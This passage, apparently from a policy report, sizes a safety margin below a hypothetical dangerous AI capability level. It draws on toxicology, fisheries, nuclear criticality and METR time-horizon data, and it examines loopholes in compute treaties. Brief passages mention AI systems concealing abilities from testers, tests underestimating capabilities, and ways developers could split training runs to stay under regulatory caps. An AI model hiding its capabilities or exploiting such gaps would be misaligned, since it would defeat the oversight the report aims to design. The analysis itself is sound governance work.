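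A small study can set the starting dose too high. If a toxicologist gives 20 animals a dose and none falls ill, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence. Smaller studies are more likely to miss harm, so they tend to produce higher "harmless" doses and looser limits. AI testing has a similar problem, because a tester who makes little effort to bring out a model's abilities will rate the model as safer. Toxicologists can instead start from a benchmark dose, which they get by fitting a curve to the results at all the doses.

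Toxicologists who use the hundredfold factor also assume that a smaller dose is never more harmful than a larger one. How much the factor reduces harm depends on the shape of the dose-response curve. If harm is proportional to dose, dividing the dose by 100 divides the harm by 100; otherwise the reduction can be larger or smaller. Hansson's entry points out that nobody knows the curve at very low doses, so nobody knows exactly how large the reduction is.

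Toxicologists know less about their failure point than engineers do, and their safety factors are far larger. But they can find a dose that makes test animals ill and divide it to set a limit for people. Weaker AI models could stand in for stronger ones, but no weak model becomes a superintelligence when testers push it harder, so these tests can't find a failure point from which to calculate a margin. People can also retrain a model or give it better tools after testing, whereas a chemical stays the same.

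### A margin calculated from the error

Fisheries scientists have the method that most resembles what a regulator of AI would want, since they calculate their margin directly from the error in their measurements. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises governments on fishing in the north-east Atlantic. It defines a danger level, B_lim, for the weight of adult fish in a stock. Below that level, the stock may produce too few young fish to replace itself. Nobody can count the fish, so ICES also sets a higher precautionary level, B_pa, which plays the part of a trigger. Magnusson, in *Bpa from Blim*, gives the formula from ICES's 2017 guidelines:

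B_pa = B_lim × exp(1.645 × σ)

Here σ is the standard error of the estimated stock on a logarithmic scale, and an error of 0.2 means that the estimate is typically off by about 20%. The formula uses 1.645 because 95% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.645 standard deviations above its average. With σ at 0.2, the multiplier is exp(0.329), or 1.39, so if the danger level is 100,000 tonnes, the precautionary level is about 139,000. A stock estimated at that size has about a 5% chance of being below the danger level.

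The margin grows with the error, but not in proportion to it. An error of 0.3 gives a multiplier of 1.64, and 0.5 gives 2.28. If scientists improve their surveys, the multiplier shrinks and the fleet can catch more, so the industry has a reason to pay for better measurement. A fixed factor like aviation's 1.5 gives no such incentive. ICES uses the same 5% for its recommended fishing rate, which Cardinale and his co-authors explain must keep the chance of a stock falling below B_lim at or under that level.

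The formula depends on an accurate σ, but people usually underestimate their own errors. In laboratory studies that Henrion (1986) reviews, the ranges people gave should have missed the truth 2% of the time but missed it 20 to 40% of the time. If a fisheries scientist states an error of 0.2 when the real one is 0.4, the margin of 1.39 leaves about a 20% chance that the stock is below the danger level, four times the intended 5%. *Statistics of past errors as a source of safety factors* proposes looking up how wrong earlier estimates of the same kind turned out to be and widening the stated range to match. Its data sets include energy forecasts, population projections and repeated measurements of physical quantities.

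The danger level, B_lim, is less scientific than the margin above it. Participants at an ICES (2022) workshop on reference points considered simpler rules that would have defined B_lim for about two-thirds of the main stocks as a fixed fraction of B_0, the stock's size without fishing. One of their concerns was that depensation, in which a shrinking population reproduces less well per fish and may not recover, might matter more than scientists had assumed. If it does, some stocks have a point of no return, and a rule of thumb could put B_lim below it.

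Fisheries scientists can at least argue about where B_lim is, because they have seen stocks collapse. The cod stock off Newfoundland collapsed around 1990, after decades of surveys and catch records. AI testers could estimate σ by repeating their tests, and the retests of old models would improve the estimate. But they have no B_lim, and the formula only multiplies whatever value someone puts in for it.

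Fish stocks are also fairly steady to measure, but ICES's *Introduction to the advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) describes its targets for sustainable catches as valid for only 5 to 10 years, because prey, predators and the climate change. By contrast, METR revised its time horizons for AI models twice in the first three months of 2026.

### Creeping up on a chain reaction

Nuclear physicists work close to a danger and can measure how close they are. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, sustains itself at 1 (the critical point), and grows above 1.

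Regulators require the calculated *k* of stored fuel to stay below 1 by a set margin, and a common limit is 0.95. The calculation must use pessimistic assumptions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires power companies to assume that the storage racks hold the most reactive fuel, and to limit the fuel they handle at one time to an amount that stays below critical under the worst feasible conditions.

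The 5% is a convention, and its size depends on the unit. LANL (2021), from the US weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, estimates *k* as the mass of fuel divided by the critical mass, all raised to the power 0.30. A *k* of 0.95 then corresponds to 84% of the critical mass, so a 5% margin in *k* is a 16% margin in mass. The size of the margin is still open to argument, even for a technology this old. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reissued draft guidance on the margin for fuel plants because an earlier draft had drawn substantive comments (NRC 2005), and later asked the public to comment on another revision (NRC 2006).

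Storage limits keep fuel away from the critical point, but operators starting a reactor have to reach it without knowing exactly where it is. They put a source of neutrons in the core and count the neutrons that come out. Each neutron from the source sets off a short chain that adds up to 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*). This total grows without limit as *k* approaches 1, so operators plot its inverse, which falls to zero at the critical point. They withdraw the neutron-absorbing control rods a little at a time and extend the line through the latest readings to zero to estimate where the critical point is.

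The US Department of Energy (DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993)) gives a worked example, and the last column below extends the line through each pair of neighbouring readings:

| Rods withdrawn (inches) | Neutrons counted per second | Starting count ÷ current count | Predicted critical point (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.000 | – |
| 2 | 55 | 0.909 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.746 | 13.2 |
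| 6 | 86 | 0.581 | 13.0 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.417 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.260 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.100 | 13.3 |

In the handbook's answer, the critical rod position is about 13 inches. But after the first step, the line predicts 22 inches, and an operator who trusted it and pulled the rods out to 15 would have gone well past critical. The first two inches of withdrawal had less effect than later ones, so the early readings made the critical point look much further away than it was. From the second step on, the prediction hardly changes.

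The usual protection is to go only part of the way to the predicted point and then predict again. An operator at 2 inches who moved half the predicted distance would stop at 12, only about an inch short of critical. Moving halfway is safe if the prediction overstates the remaining distance by less than a factor of two, and this one overstated it by a factor of 1.8. *Approach to Critical (2004)*, training notes on the Bruce B reactors, describes a longer series of halvings. After a long shutdown, the reactor contains about 20 parts per million more gadolinium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, than it would at the critical point. Halving the excess ten times leaves 0.02 parts per million and puts *k* about 0.0006 below 1. Each halving roughly doubles the reactor's power, so the ten together raise it about a thousandfold.

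Physicists have repeated this so often that it is a teaching exercise. At TU Dresden, students raise the lower half of a small reactor's core towards the upper half in steps, and use the neutron counts to work out the position at which the reaction would sustain itself. The Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia runs a similar experiment to find how many fuel elements a self-sustaining reaction needs.

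Extrapolation works here because a tested theory predicts that the inverse count reaches zero exactly where the danger begins. Operators take the readings in a harmless region and can put the rods back if a reading worries them. A small overshoot is usually recoverable, because a little under 1% of the neutrons in uranium fuel emerge seconds or minutes late, which slows the growth of the chain reaction enough for people to react.

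AI developers have a harmless region, or at least one that hasn't produced a catastrophe so far, and they could take smaller steps as models get stronger, as Anthropic once suggested. But none of the usual measures of ability reaches zero, or any other special value, at the line. A time horizon of 1,000 hours just looks somewhat longer than one of 900. The share of AI research that still needs people might behave more like the inverse count, if a self-sustaining process begins when that share reaches zero. A later section considers this possibility.

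### Whether a factor covers dangers that nobody has foreseen

All four methods need some knowledge of where the danger is, and for AI that knowledge is missing. But Hansson argues that safety factors are most useful for what people can't calculate. In *Safe Design* he lists five things that engineers expect a safety factor to cover: loads heavier than foreseen, materials worse than foreseen, a mistaken theory of how the structure fails, an unknown way of failing, and human error. Engineers can often describe the variation in loads and materials with probabilities. The other three are mistakes in the engineers' own understanding, and he finds it hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

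Even for loads and materials, the risk of a rare failure is hard to estimate. Engineers seldom have enough data to tell which of several similar curves describes the strength of a material. The curves nearly agree in the middle but differ greatly at the extremes, where failures happen. Suppose strength averages 200 with a spread of 20, and load averages 100 with a spread of 10. If both follow ordinary bell curves, about 3.9 structures in a million fail. If they follow lognormal curves, which are slightly lopsided, about 0.45 in a million fail. The engineer could not afford enough tests to tell which is right, and the choice changes her estimate of the risk almost ninefold.

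*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, by contrast, argues that the safety factor varies from one structure to the next, so no single value of it has any engineering significance. It proposes using the probability of failure instead. The two beams with a safety factor of 1.5 but failure rates of 0.3% and 6% are a good argument for this. But the probability of failure is also an incomplete description, because two systems with the same probability can fail in different ways and with very different severity, as Broccardo and Royset point out in *Beyond the Design Point*.

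Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, recommend using both probabilistic design and safety factors. They find probabilities useful for setting priorities and judging how much a safety measure helps, but safety factors indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. Aerospace engineers have reached roughly the same view. Muller and Schmid (1978) expected designers to use reliability calculations more often but still need some safety factor. Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, describe how engineers can combine the two by using detailed studies of loads and strengths to choose the factors.

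Hansson describes a shipbuilder whose boat is designed to be unsinkable. A risk analysis puts the chance of sinking extremely low and finds that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer would fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. The case for stopping below the line even when every test looks good is similar.

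I find the argument convincing as a reason to have a margin, but much less helpful for deciding how large it should be. By Hansson's own account, engineers usually set separate safety factors for particular ways of failing, such as bending out of shape or fatigue. Extra strength against an expected load gives some protection against an unknown danger only if that danger also gets worse with load. A beam with a factor of 3 can still corrode. Similarly, a regulator who kept models a factor of ten below a dangerous time horizon would not make anyone safer from a danger that had little to do with time horizons.

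Unknown dangers are also easier to quantify than Hansson suggests. *Statistics of past errors* proposes counting how often outcomes surprised the people who made past estimates, which requires a long enough list of estimates but no knowledge of what the next surprise will be. AI has the beginnings of such a list, including the forecasts that put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035. But a record of bad forecasts shows only how wrong people tend to be about AI's abilities, not the level of ability at which AI becomes dangerous.

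Lifeboats are a separate barrier that works even if the hull fails for a reason nobody imagined. The *Titanic*, which its owners believed unsinkable, had lifeboats for only about half the people on board. Hansson concludes that a better hull does not justify carrying fewer lifeboats. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 engineering principles into four groups: designs that remove the danger altogether, safety reserves, designs that fail safely, and procedures. For AI, a margin in capability would be one barrier, and reliable ways to shut a system down would be another.

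Reserves also have drawbacks. In an encyclopedia entry, Hansson compares them to the extra strength in a tree trunk, which helps the tree survive storms. But a tree that grows too thick a trunk can lose light to taller, thinner neighbours. Marcus and Raus made a similar point about a country that bans strong AI on its own.

Clausen and Cantwell use the rule that drivers should stay three seconds behind the car in front to explain how a margin can be reasonable without a full calculation of costs and risks. Two seconds would leave too little time for people who react slowly, and four would add little, so three is good enough. They think the rule came from practice rather than theory, and they find that people in other fields also chose safety factors partly because the factors "work". Drivers can learn from practice because too short a gap usually leads to hard braking and only sometimes to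 a crash, and there are always other drivers left to learn from the mistake. A government that set too small a margin below superintelligence might not get a chance to correct it.

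## Sizing a margin for AI capability

ICES's formula multiplies a known danger level by an allowance for error. Nobody knows the danger level for AI, but a regulator can still work out the allowance. It is easiest to start by assuming a danger level, and the one used here is again an invented time horizon of 1,000 hours.

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so it is natural to measure the margin in doublings. A margin of one doubling sets the trigger at half the line, two doublings at a quarter, and *m* doublings at 1/2^*m* of the line.

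### A worked example

Suppose a model scores just under the trigger. Its developer goes on improving it, and nobody tests it again until the next scheduled date. That test puts the model over the trigger, but officials need time to check the result, hear the developer's objections and enforce a halt, and the developer may keep working in the meantime. The scores may also have been too low, through bad luck or because the testers failed to draw out everything the model could do. To keep the model under the line through all of this, the regulator needs

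margin = (months between tests + months to respond) / months per doubling + test error + elicitation allowance

with the margin, the error and the allowance all in doublings. The figures below are illustrative.

| What the margin covers | Assumption | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Growth between tests | A test every 3 months, horizons doubling every 4 | 0.75 |
| Growth during the response | 2 months to decide and enforce | 0.5 |
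| Test error | Top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, 2.3 times the central estimate | 1.2 |
| Elicitation gap | Someone could get twice the horizon that testers got | 1 |
| Total | | about 3.4 |

A margin of 3.4 doublings is a factor of about 11, which puts the trigger at 92 hours. At one doubling every four months, that is roughly 14 months before the line. The strongest public systems, at about 40 hours, would reach the trigger in about five months. Four months is slightly shorter than the 131-day doubling time that METR measured for models released since 2023.

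The two-month response time is a guess, but testing alone can take up a good part of it. METR spent two weeks evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Eight days in, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version under test, and METR had to collect its results again. If the law automatically stopped work after any result over the trigger, and let officials argue afterwards, the margin would not need the half doubling that covers the response, and the trigger could rise to about 130 hours.

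### Whether to add the errors

The top of METR's interval is a bad case, because chance in the choice of tasks and in the runs would put the true horizon above it in only about one test in 40. Adding a bad case of poor elicitation assumes that both errors are large at once. If the errors are independent, the usual way of combining them gives √(1.2² + 1²), or about 1.6 doublings instead of 2.2. The total falls to 2.8 doublings, a factor of 7, and the trigger rises to about 143 hours.

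That is slightly too generous. Independent errors partly cancel because one may be high while the other is low, but the elicitation gap only ever makes a score too low. The margin should include the typical shortfall in full and combine only the variation around it with the other error. If testers usually miss half a doubling and in a bad case miss a whole one, the margin is 1.25 + 0.5 + √(1.2² + 0.5²), or about 3.0 doublings, which puts the trigger at about 120 hours. The errors may not be independent either, since a rushed team with too few tasks will probably make both larger. A careful drafter would keep the factor of 11.

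### Which input matters most

Changing one or two assumptions at a time shows how much each of them matters:

| Change to the example | Doublings | Trigger (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 92 |
| Doubling every 196 days, METR's trend since 2019 | 3.0 | 128 |
| Doubling every 89 days, METR's trend since 2024 | 3.9 | 67 |
| Test error from Claude Mythos Preview | 4.0 | 61 |
| Both the 89-day doubling and the Mythos error | 4.5 | 44 |
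| Monthly tests | 2.9 | 130 |
| An elicitation gap of four times instead of two | 4.4 | 46 |

With the 89-day doubling time, the regulator has to set the trigger lower and still gets less warning, about 11 months instead of 14. Using the wider Mythos interval as well puts the trigger at 44 hours, which the strongest public systems would reach in about two weeks.

Test error has by far the widest range. For GPT-5.6 Sol, if testers discard the attempts in which the model cheated, the top of METR's interval is 7.3 doublings above the estimate. A margin that large would put the trigger at a time horizon of about 80 minutes, which models passed in 2025. The sensible response to such a result is to get a better test rather than outlaw two years of models.

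A regulator can avoid the problem by leaving test error out of the trigger and counting it against each model instead. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that developers could check whether the upper end of a result's confidence interval is below the threshold. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they call for more testing with a larger sample. In the example, the top of the interval would then have to stay under a trigger of 210 hours. A developer whose model was tested as precisely as Opus 4.5 would still have to stop at a central estimate of 92 hours, but one who tested on twice as many long tasks could go further.

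This doesn't work for the elicitation gap, because confidence intervals don't include it. One doubling is only an assumption, and testers can easily miss more. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with its own software, but under an hour with OpenAI's Codex software. A tester using only the Codex software would have missed at least 1.4 doublings.

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) offers a way to reason about this allowance. It ranks tests by the level of danger each can reveal, and its estimate is the highest level that any test has shown. The estimate can therefore be too low but never too high. Each part of the scale has a sensitivity, the rate at which tests there catch what a model can do. If the sensitivity is a constant *k* per doubling, the chance that the tests still miss a model *d* doublings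 past a threshold is e^(−*kd*). A regulator who wants a 95% chance of noticing by the time a model is one doubling past the threshold needs a *k* of 3. At that sensitivity the estimate is typically about 20% too low, so an allowance of one doubling is enough only if the tests are rather good. If tasks of hundreds of hours are scarce and *k* there is only 1.5, the same 95% chance requires an allowance of two doublings.

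The model depends on ranking every danger on one scale, and Bova and colleagues admit that the sensitivity will usually be hard to measure accurately. Their advice to divide the money between tests near the current frontier and tests well beyond it is still useful, because the harder tests limit how long a crossing can go unnoticed.

### Margins that people have published

The same METR report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes the published calculation closest to the worked example, an estimate of how capable OpenAI's models could become over the next six months. METR resampled its data many times, each time drawing both a plausible growth rate for OpenAI's models and a plausible current horizon. It projected forward as if the model had existed 60 days earlier, in case OpenAI had been using something as good privately before the release. It then took the 97.5th percentile of the projections for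 each future date, which was 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. METR thought most ways of doing the calculation would give less than 20 hours.

The worked example's method gives a higher figure than METR's. Eight months of growth is two doublings, and the top of METR's interval for the model adds another 1.1 doublings. Together they turn 2 hours 42 minutes into about 23 hours. METR's figure is lower partly because few of its samples combine fast growth with a high starting point.

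In May 2026, a month after the end of the projection, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, above the 13 hours 25 minutes intended as a worst case. The comparison is imperfect because the projection covered only OpenAI's models and METR had since changed its tasks. The rounder limit of 20 hours may have held, though the interval for Mythos Preview extends far beyond it. METR had warned that it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

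The 60-day allowance also shows why a ban has to cover models in private use. If inspectors tested only public releases, the margin in the worked example would have to be half a doubling larger.

METR judged that systems with a 20-hour horizon would still be unable to speed up AI research tenfold, or to acquire computers and money and keep themselves running against opposition, but it didn't calculate where the danger starts. One reason for its judgment was that systems able to solve many hour-long programming problems still made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. METR also relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI, such as that the company had shared any technique it knew would drastically improve the results. OpenAI gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit, so outsiders can't fully check them. A government would need the legal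 power to demand that information.

Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a margin for models that anyone will be able to download. Anthropic had defined a dangerous level of weapons knowledge by comparison with human experts, and Raman and colleagues suggest stopping around halfway to expert level. On a scale of time horizons, halfway is one doubling, which is less than the 1.25 doublings of growth in the worked example. Expertise in chemistry is a different scale, though, and the remaining half could take much more or less than four months.

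They also advise against setting a threshold so low that it covers any detectable gain, because developers would then have a reason not to look for small gains. They reject judging each new model only against those already available because, as in the sorites argument, the accepted level of risk could then rise with every release.

Anthropic's sixfold buffer, since abandoned, equaled 2.6 doublings of effective compute, not of time horizon. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the EU's code of practice requires companies to quantify their margin, taking into account the gaps in their tests. If that is right, regulators will have company figures to compare.

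### When nobody knows where the line is

The calculation so far has taken the line's position as given. If the line is the level at which a catastrophe becomes possible, its position is the least certain number of all. A developer or government then has to decide on each step without knowing whether it is the one that crosses. If a step brings a benefit *B*, has a chance *p* of crossing the line, and crossing costs *L*, the step is worth taking only if

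*B* > *p* × *L*.

Dividing a doubling into 70 updates of about 1% each doesn't change how the risk compares with the benefit, because a smaller step has a smaller chance of crossing the threshold but also brings a smaller benefit. This answers the developer who argues that 1% more can't matter.

The probabilities from the debate between Tegmark and Ball illustrate the rule. Suppose the next doubling would save 2 million lives, crossing the line would kill all 8.3 billion people, and the total risk is spread evenly over the next ten doublings. At Ball's 0.01%, the next doubling carries an expected loss of 83,000 lives, so it is well worth taking. At Labenz's minimum of 1%, the expected loss is 8.3 million lives, more than the doubling would save. If waiting a year for better tests would make the step safer, taking it now is harder to justify, because the only benefit of not waiting is having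 the model a year sooner.

The chance of crossing the line can also change after each safe step, depending on what people believed at the start. People therefore disagree about when to stop partly because they disagree about what a safe step shows. Someone who is sure the line is within the next ten doublings, and thinks each is equally likely, should put the chance of crossing it at 10% for the first doubling, 11% for the second and 12.5% for the third, since each safe step leaves fewer places for the line to be. If the benefit of a doubling were worth 12% of the loss, that person should take two and stop. Someone who thinks every doubling carries the same independent risk learns nothing from surviving and should either never start or keep going indefinitely. A third person might think that the danger, if it exists, is probably close, and should grow more confident with each safe step.

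Climate economists have studied a similar problem. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) simulates a policymaker who knows that the climate may change abruptly and irreversibly at an unknown threshold, and who learns where that threshold is by watching how the climate responds in each period. The possibility of tipping made the best carbon tax rise more strongly over time and lowered the best peak temperature by up to 0.5°C. The policymaker keeps moving towards the threshold, but with increasing restraint, and turns back sooner than one who ignored the threshold.

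Learning of this kind works only if people can notice a crossing. Tankov (2025) assumes that society gets only noisy evidence of whether it has passed a tipping point. The best policy then alternates between strong and weak periods, depending on how likely people think it is that they have crossed. So if a ban tightened after alarming tests and loosened after reassuring ones, that might not be a sign of bad management. But an AI system could conceal its abilities, and a stolen copy could go undetected, so a year without visible problems would be weak evidence that the last step was safe.

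Both climate models also assume that people adapt after tipping. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence think that superintelligence might leave nobody to adapt. That would make *L* larger, and a larger *L* means stopping earlier.

A regulator could combine the two calculations by choosing an acceptable chance of crossing and treating the level of ability that carries that chance as the line. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends something close to this. It argues that abilities are easier to evaluate than risk, but that the risk a society will accept can help decide where to limit ability. For the person who is sure that the line is within ten doublings of today's 40 hours, a 10% chance of crossing corresponds to 80 hours. A margin of 3.4 doublings below that puts the trigger at about 7 hours, a level that models passed early in 2026. Subtracting the whole margin from such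 a cautious line is pessimistic, for the same reason that adding two bad cases is. But essentially the same reasoning led Scher and colleagues to put their ceiling below models that already exist. The drop from 92 hours to 7 comes entirely from a belief about the line, and it is larger than the effect of any row in the table.

### Jumps and mismatched scales

The formula assumes smooth growth, but new models arrive in steps. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, each new record on METR's scale was up to about twice the previous one. A whole doubling could therefore happen between two tests, so a safer allowance for that row is 1 rather than 0.75, which lowers the trigger to about 78 hours.

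A much larger jump would exceed the margin. METR said it couldn't rule out such a jump from a breakthrough in methods or an especially large increase in compute. Tests can't detect a breakthrough in advance, but a developer knows about a large increase in compute before it begins, so a regulator could require an extra test or a wider margin before any unusually large run. Growth could also speed up if AI systems do more of the research, in which case a margin of 3.4 doublings would last far less than 14 months.

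The scale may also measure the wrong thing. METR found that time horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. That gap is five to seven doublings, larger than the whole margin in the example. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, could manage only about two minutes of real-world coffee-making. A trigger would therefore mean very little unless it named the kind of task. Software may be the cautious choice, because AI systems are strong there and the trigger would come early. But the abilities a system would need to escape control might include persuasion and secrecy, which METR's collection doesn't measure on this scale.

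Long horizons are also ambiguous. The tasks in METR's original collection are self-contained and involve no exchanges with a person, while most projects that take people months require working with others. METR therefore can't say whether a system with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets a manager's usual feedback on a three-year project, or could do the whole job alone. A line at 1,000 hours, about six months of full-time work, is ambiguous in the same way.

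### Measurements that would replace the assumptions

Response time would be the easiest assumption to replace with a measurement. A regulator could run a drill in which testers report a fake result above the trigger, and record how long the developer's computers take to stop. Inspectors could replace the assumed growth rate with one measured on unreleased models, which would also show how far private systems are ahead of public ones. For the elicitation gap, the regulator could retest old models with newer techniques and set an allowance that covers the original tests' shortfall for 95% of them.

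Reducing test error takes a lot of labor. METR thinks that measuring a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. Timing one person on each of 300 100-hour tasks would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of one person's work. A 50% horizon needs fewer tasks, but a regulator would need new ones as models improve.

No experiment can safely find the line, but researchers can measure how much AI systems with a given time horizon speed up AI research. According to METR's note, this would require recording, for tasks of a known length, how long a person working with an AI system spends writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and writing code by hand. Screen recordings or logs from programming software could supply the data. With enough of it, a regulator could replace the invented 1,000 hours with the horizon at which AI research would run,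 say, twice as fast.

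## Gains that no training-run rule counts

The worked example assumed that growth comes from new models, which officials can test one at a time. A finished model can also improve without another large training run. Developers update it in small steps, users give it notes and tools, and companies run many copies together. If these gains totaled 3.4 doublings of time horizon, they would use up the example's whole margin without any single run attracting a regulator's attention.

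### How a finished model gets better

A training rule can apply only where the network's weights change. Repeated small rounds of extra training do change them, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 gives an idea of how much capability they can add. DeepSeek made R1 by further training the base model behind DeepSeek-V3, largely with reinforcement learning. Rounded estimates from Scher and colleagues imply that this extra training took about 10^24 FLOP, or ten runs at the 10^23 cap that their draft treaty sets for post-training.

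A chain of small runs may add less than one long run, because training on new material tends to damage what a network learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In 2025 a group at MIT published SEAL, a method in which a small model writes its own training material about a passage and then trains on it. The model's score on questions about the passage, without the passage in view, rose from about 33% to 47%. But as it went through more updates, it got worse at questions about earlier passages.

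Learning from users changes the weights too. Cursor, which makes programming software, has a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and it retrains that model on which suggestions users accept and reject. In September 2025 Cursor said that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate, and that the company could release an update and collect fresh data on it in about two hours. These are the company's own figures for a narrow task.

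The other gains leave the weights alone:

- **Written memory.** Anthropic reported in September 2025 that its models did 39% better on an internal test of long searches when they could save notes to files and the software cleared old material from their context. Clearing alone gave 29%, so the notes added only about 8% on top.
- **Better tools.** The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025, repeatedly rewrote its own software while the model inside it stayed fixed. Its success rate on a set of real programming problems rose from 20% to 50%.
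- **More computing per answer.** Claude Fable 5.2 gains three index points at its maximum setting, but METR quadrupled an older model's budget and saw almost no change.
- **Many copies.** In June 2025 Anthropic said that a team of copies beat a single one by 90% on its own research test. Such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so some of the gain comes from spending more.

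None of these results is measured in doublings of the time horizon, as the margin is, but METR's curve allows a rough conversion. On that curve the odds of success on a task are (*h*/*t*)^β, so a change that multiplies the odds by *R* multiplies the time horizon by *R*^(1/β). The Darwin Gödel Machine went from odds of one to four to even odds, so *R* is 4. That makes the horizon four times longer if β is 1 (2 doublings) and ten times longer if β is 0.6 (3.3 doublings). The upper figure is almost the whole margin, but it is surely too high as an estimate of what testers would miss. The agent started out very basic and ended up about as good as the best hand-built agents of the time, and a competent tester would have used one of those from the start.

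### A system that learns its job after release

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, described a much larger gain of this kind to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said people start with a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn as they go, and the superintelligence he has in mind would do the same. He compared it to "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", whom its makers would send off to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He agreed with Patel that this meant a mind that can learn every job rather than one that already knows them all.

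If Patel is right, no training run produces superintelligence. On release, the system can't do most jobs, so it isn't superintelligent by this report's definition. He added that copies in different jobs could pool what they had learned, which people can't do. The pooled model would be superintelligent in practice, even if no AI had improved its own design.

The compute for this could be small. Training on one token takes about six operations for each weight in use. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights and a copy reads and writes 50 tokens a second for a working year of 2,000 hours. That makes 360 million tokens, and training on all of them once takes

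360 million × 100 billion × 6 ≈ 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

One copy uses about 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 2% of the amount at which the MIRI draft starts to require permission. One copy for each of the roughly 870 detailed occupations in the US government's classification would use about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP in all, about as much as two post-training runs at the cap.

The estimate assumes that a model can learn a job from one pass over a year's experience, which today's methods seem far from doing. Current models need many more examples than people do, and learning by trial and error would multiply the compute required. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude keep notes about their users between conversations, and Cursor retrains a narrow model, but learning a whole profession from experience still appears to be a research goal. Sutskever has guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person is five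 to 20 years away. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling up existing methods would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more confident. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind their algorithm, continual backprop. The algorithm keeps resetting a small share of a network's least-used units. Tests that Sutton's group published in 2024 mainly showed that it can keep a network able to learn new things, which is different from remembering old ones.

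Sutton and Javed also argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent must always update its knowledge. If so, a test on release day can't establish everything a system will be able to do. They aim to build a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, though nobody is close to doing so. One H100 chip draws 700 watts, so inspectors who look for hidden data centres by their power use would never find such a machine.

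### What the rules count

MIRI's draft treaty defines a training run as "any computational process" that optimises an AI's parameters, so a model that updates its weights from use is being trained. But no article requires the compute from successive runs to be added together. A developer could therefore legally carry out twenty runs of 5 × 10^22 FLOP each, for a total of 10^24 FLOP, ten times the post-training cap.

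The draft has some protection against this. It restricts research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds, and inspectors have to approve every run above 10^22. They would presumably notice the pattern after 19 runs on the same model, but it would be up to them whether to stop the twentieth.

Training runs below 10^22 FLOP don't need permission, but a hundred runs just under that level add up to about 10^24 FLOP. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to do them, so the limit on chips constrains such a cluster even though the cap on training runs doesn't. A declared site with 1,000 H100s would need 12 days. Inspectors at that site check whether the chips are being used for anything prohibited, and none of the hundred runs is prohibited. They could argue that the hundred runs are one process, but the draft doesn't specify where one process ends and the next begins.

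The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models also excludes methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. In the commentary, which is stricter, Scher and colleagues want the research ban to cover better ways of running a finished model, and they expect officials to watch for new prompting methods that make an old AI perform much better on some critical test. Negotiators would have to choose between the two positions.

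Learning during use would also make inspection harder. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could allow only slow connections and be fairly sure that nobody was training. A system that learns while it serves users trains and runs on the same chips, and a more efficient learning method might not need fast connections.

The research ban is the draft's best defence against such a method, but the research may be easy to hide. Sutskever told Patel that no experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64 chips from 2017, which he thinks equal about two of today's. That is well within the unmonitored limit of 16. Patel replied that the transformer became the standard design only after people had shown that it worked at larger and larger scales. A ceiling would still block that stage.

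Other rules treat later changes quite differently:

| Rule | Later training it covers | Notes, tools and running time |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | Each run separately, up to 10^23 FLOP | Outside the caps |
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models (2025) | Another company's modification, if it uses more than a third of the original compute | Outside the test |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | All later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, added to the original run | Outside the total |
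| S. 2938, a US Senate bill (2025) | Work by anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system | Depends on what "modifies" means |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Reportedly any modification of a system above 10^25 FLOP during the pause | Depends on what "modify" means |

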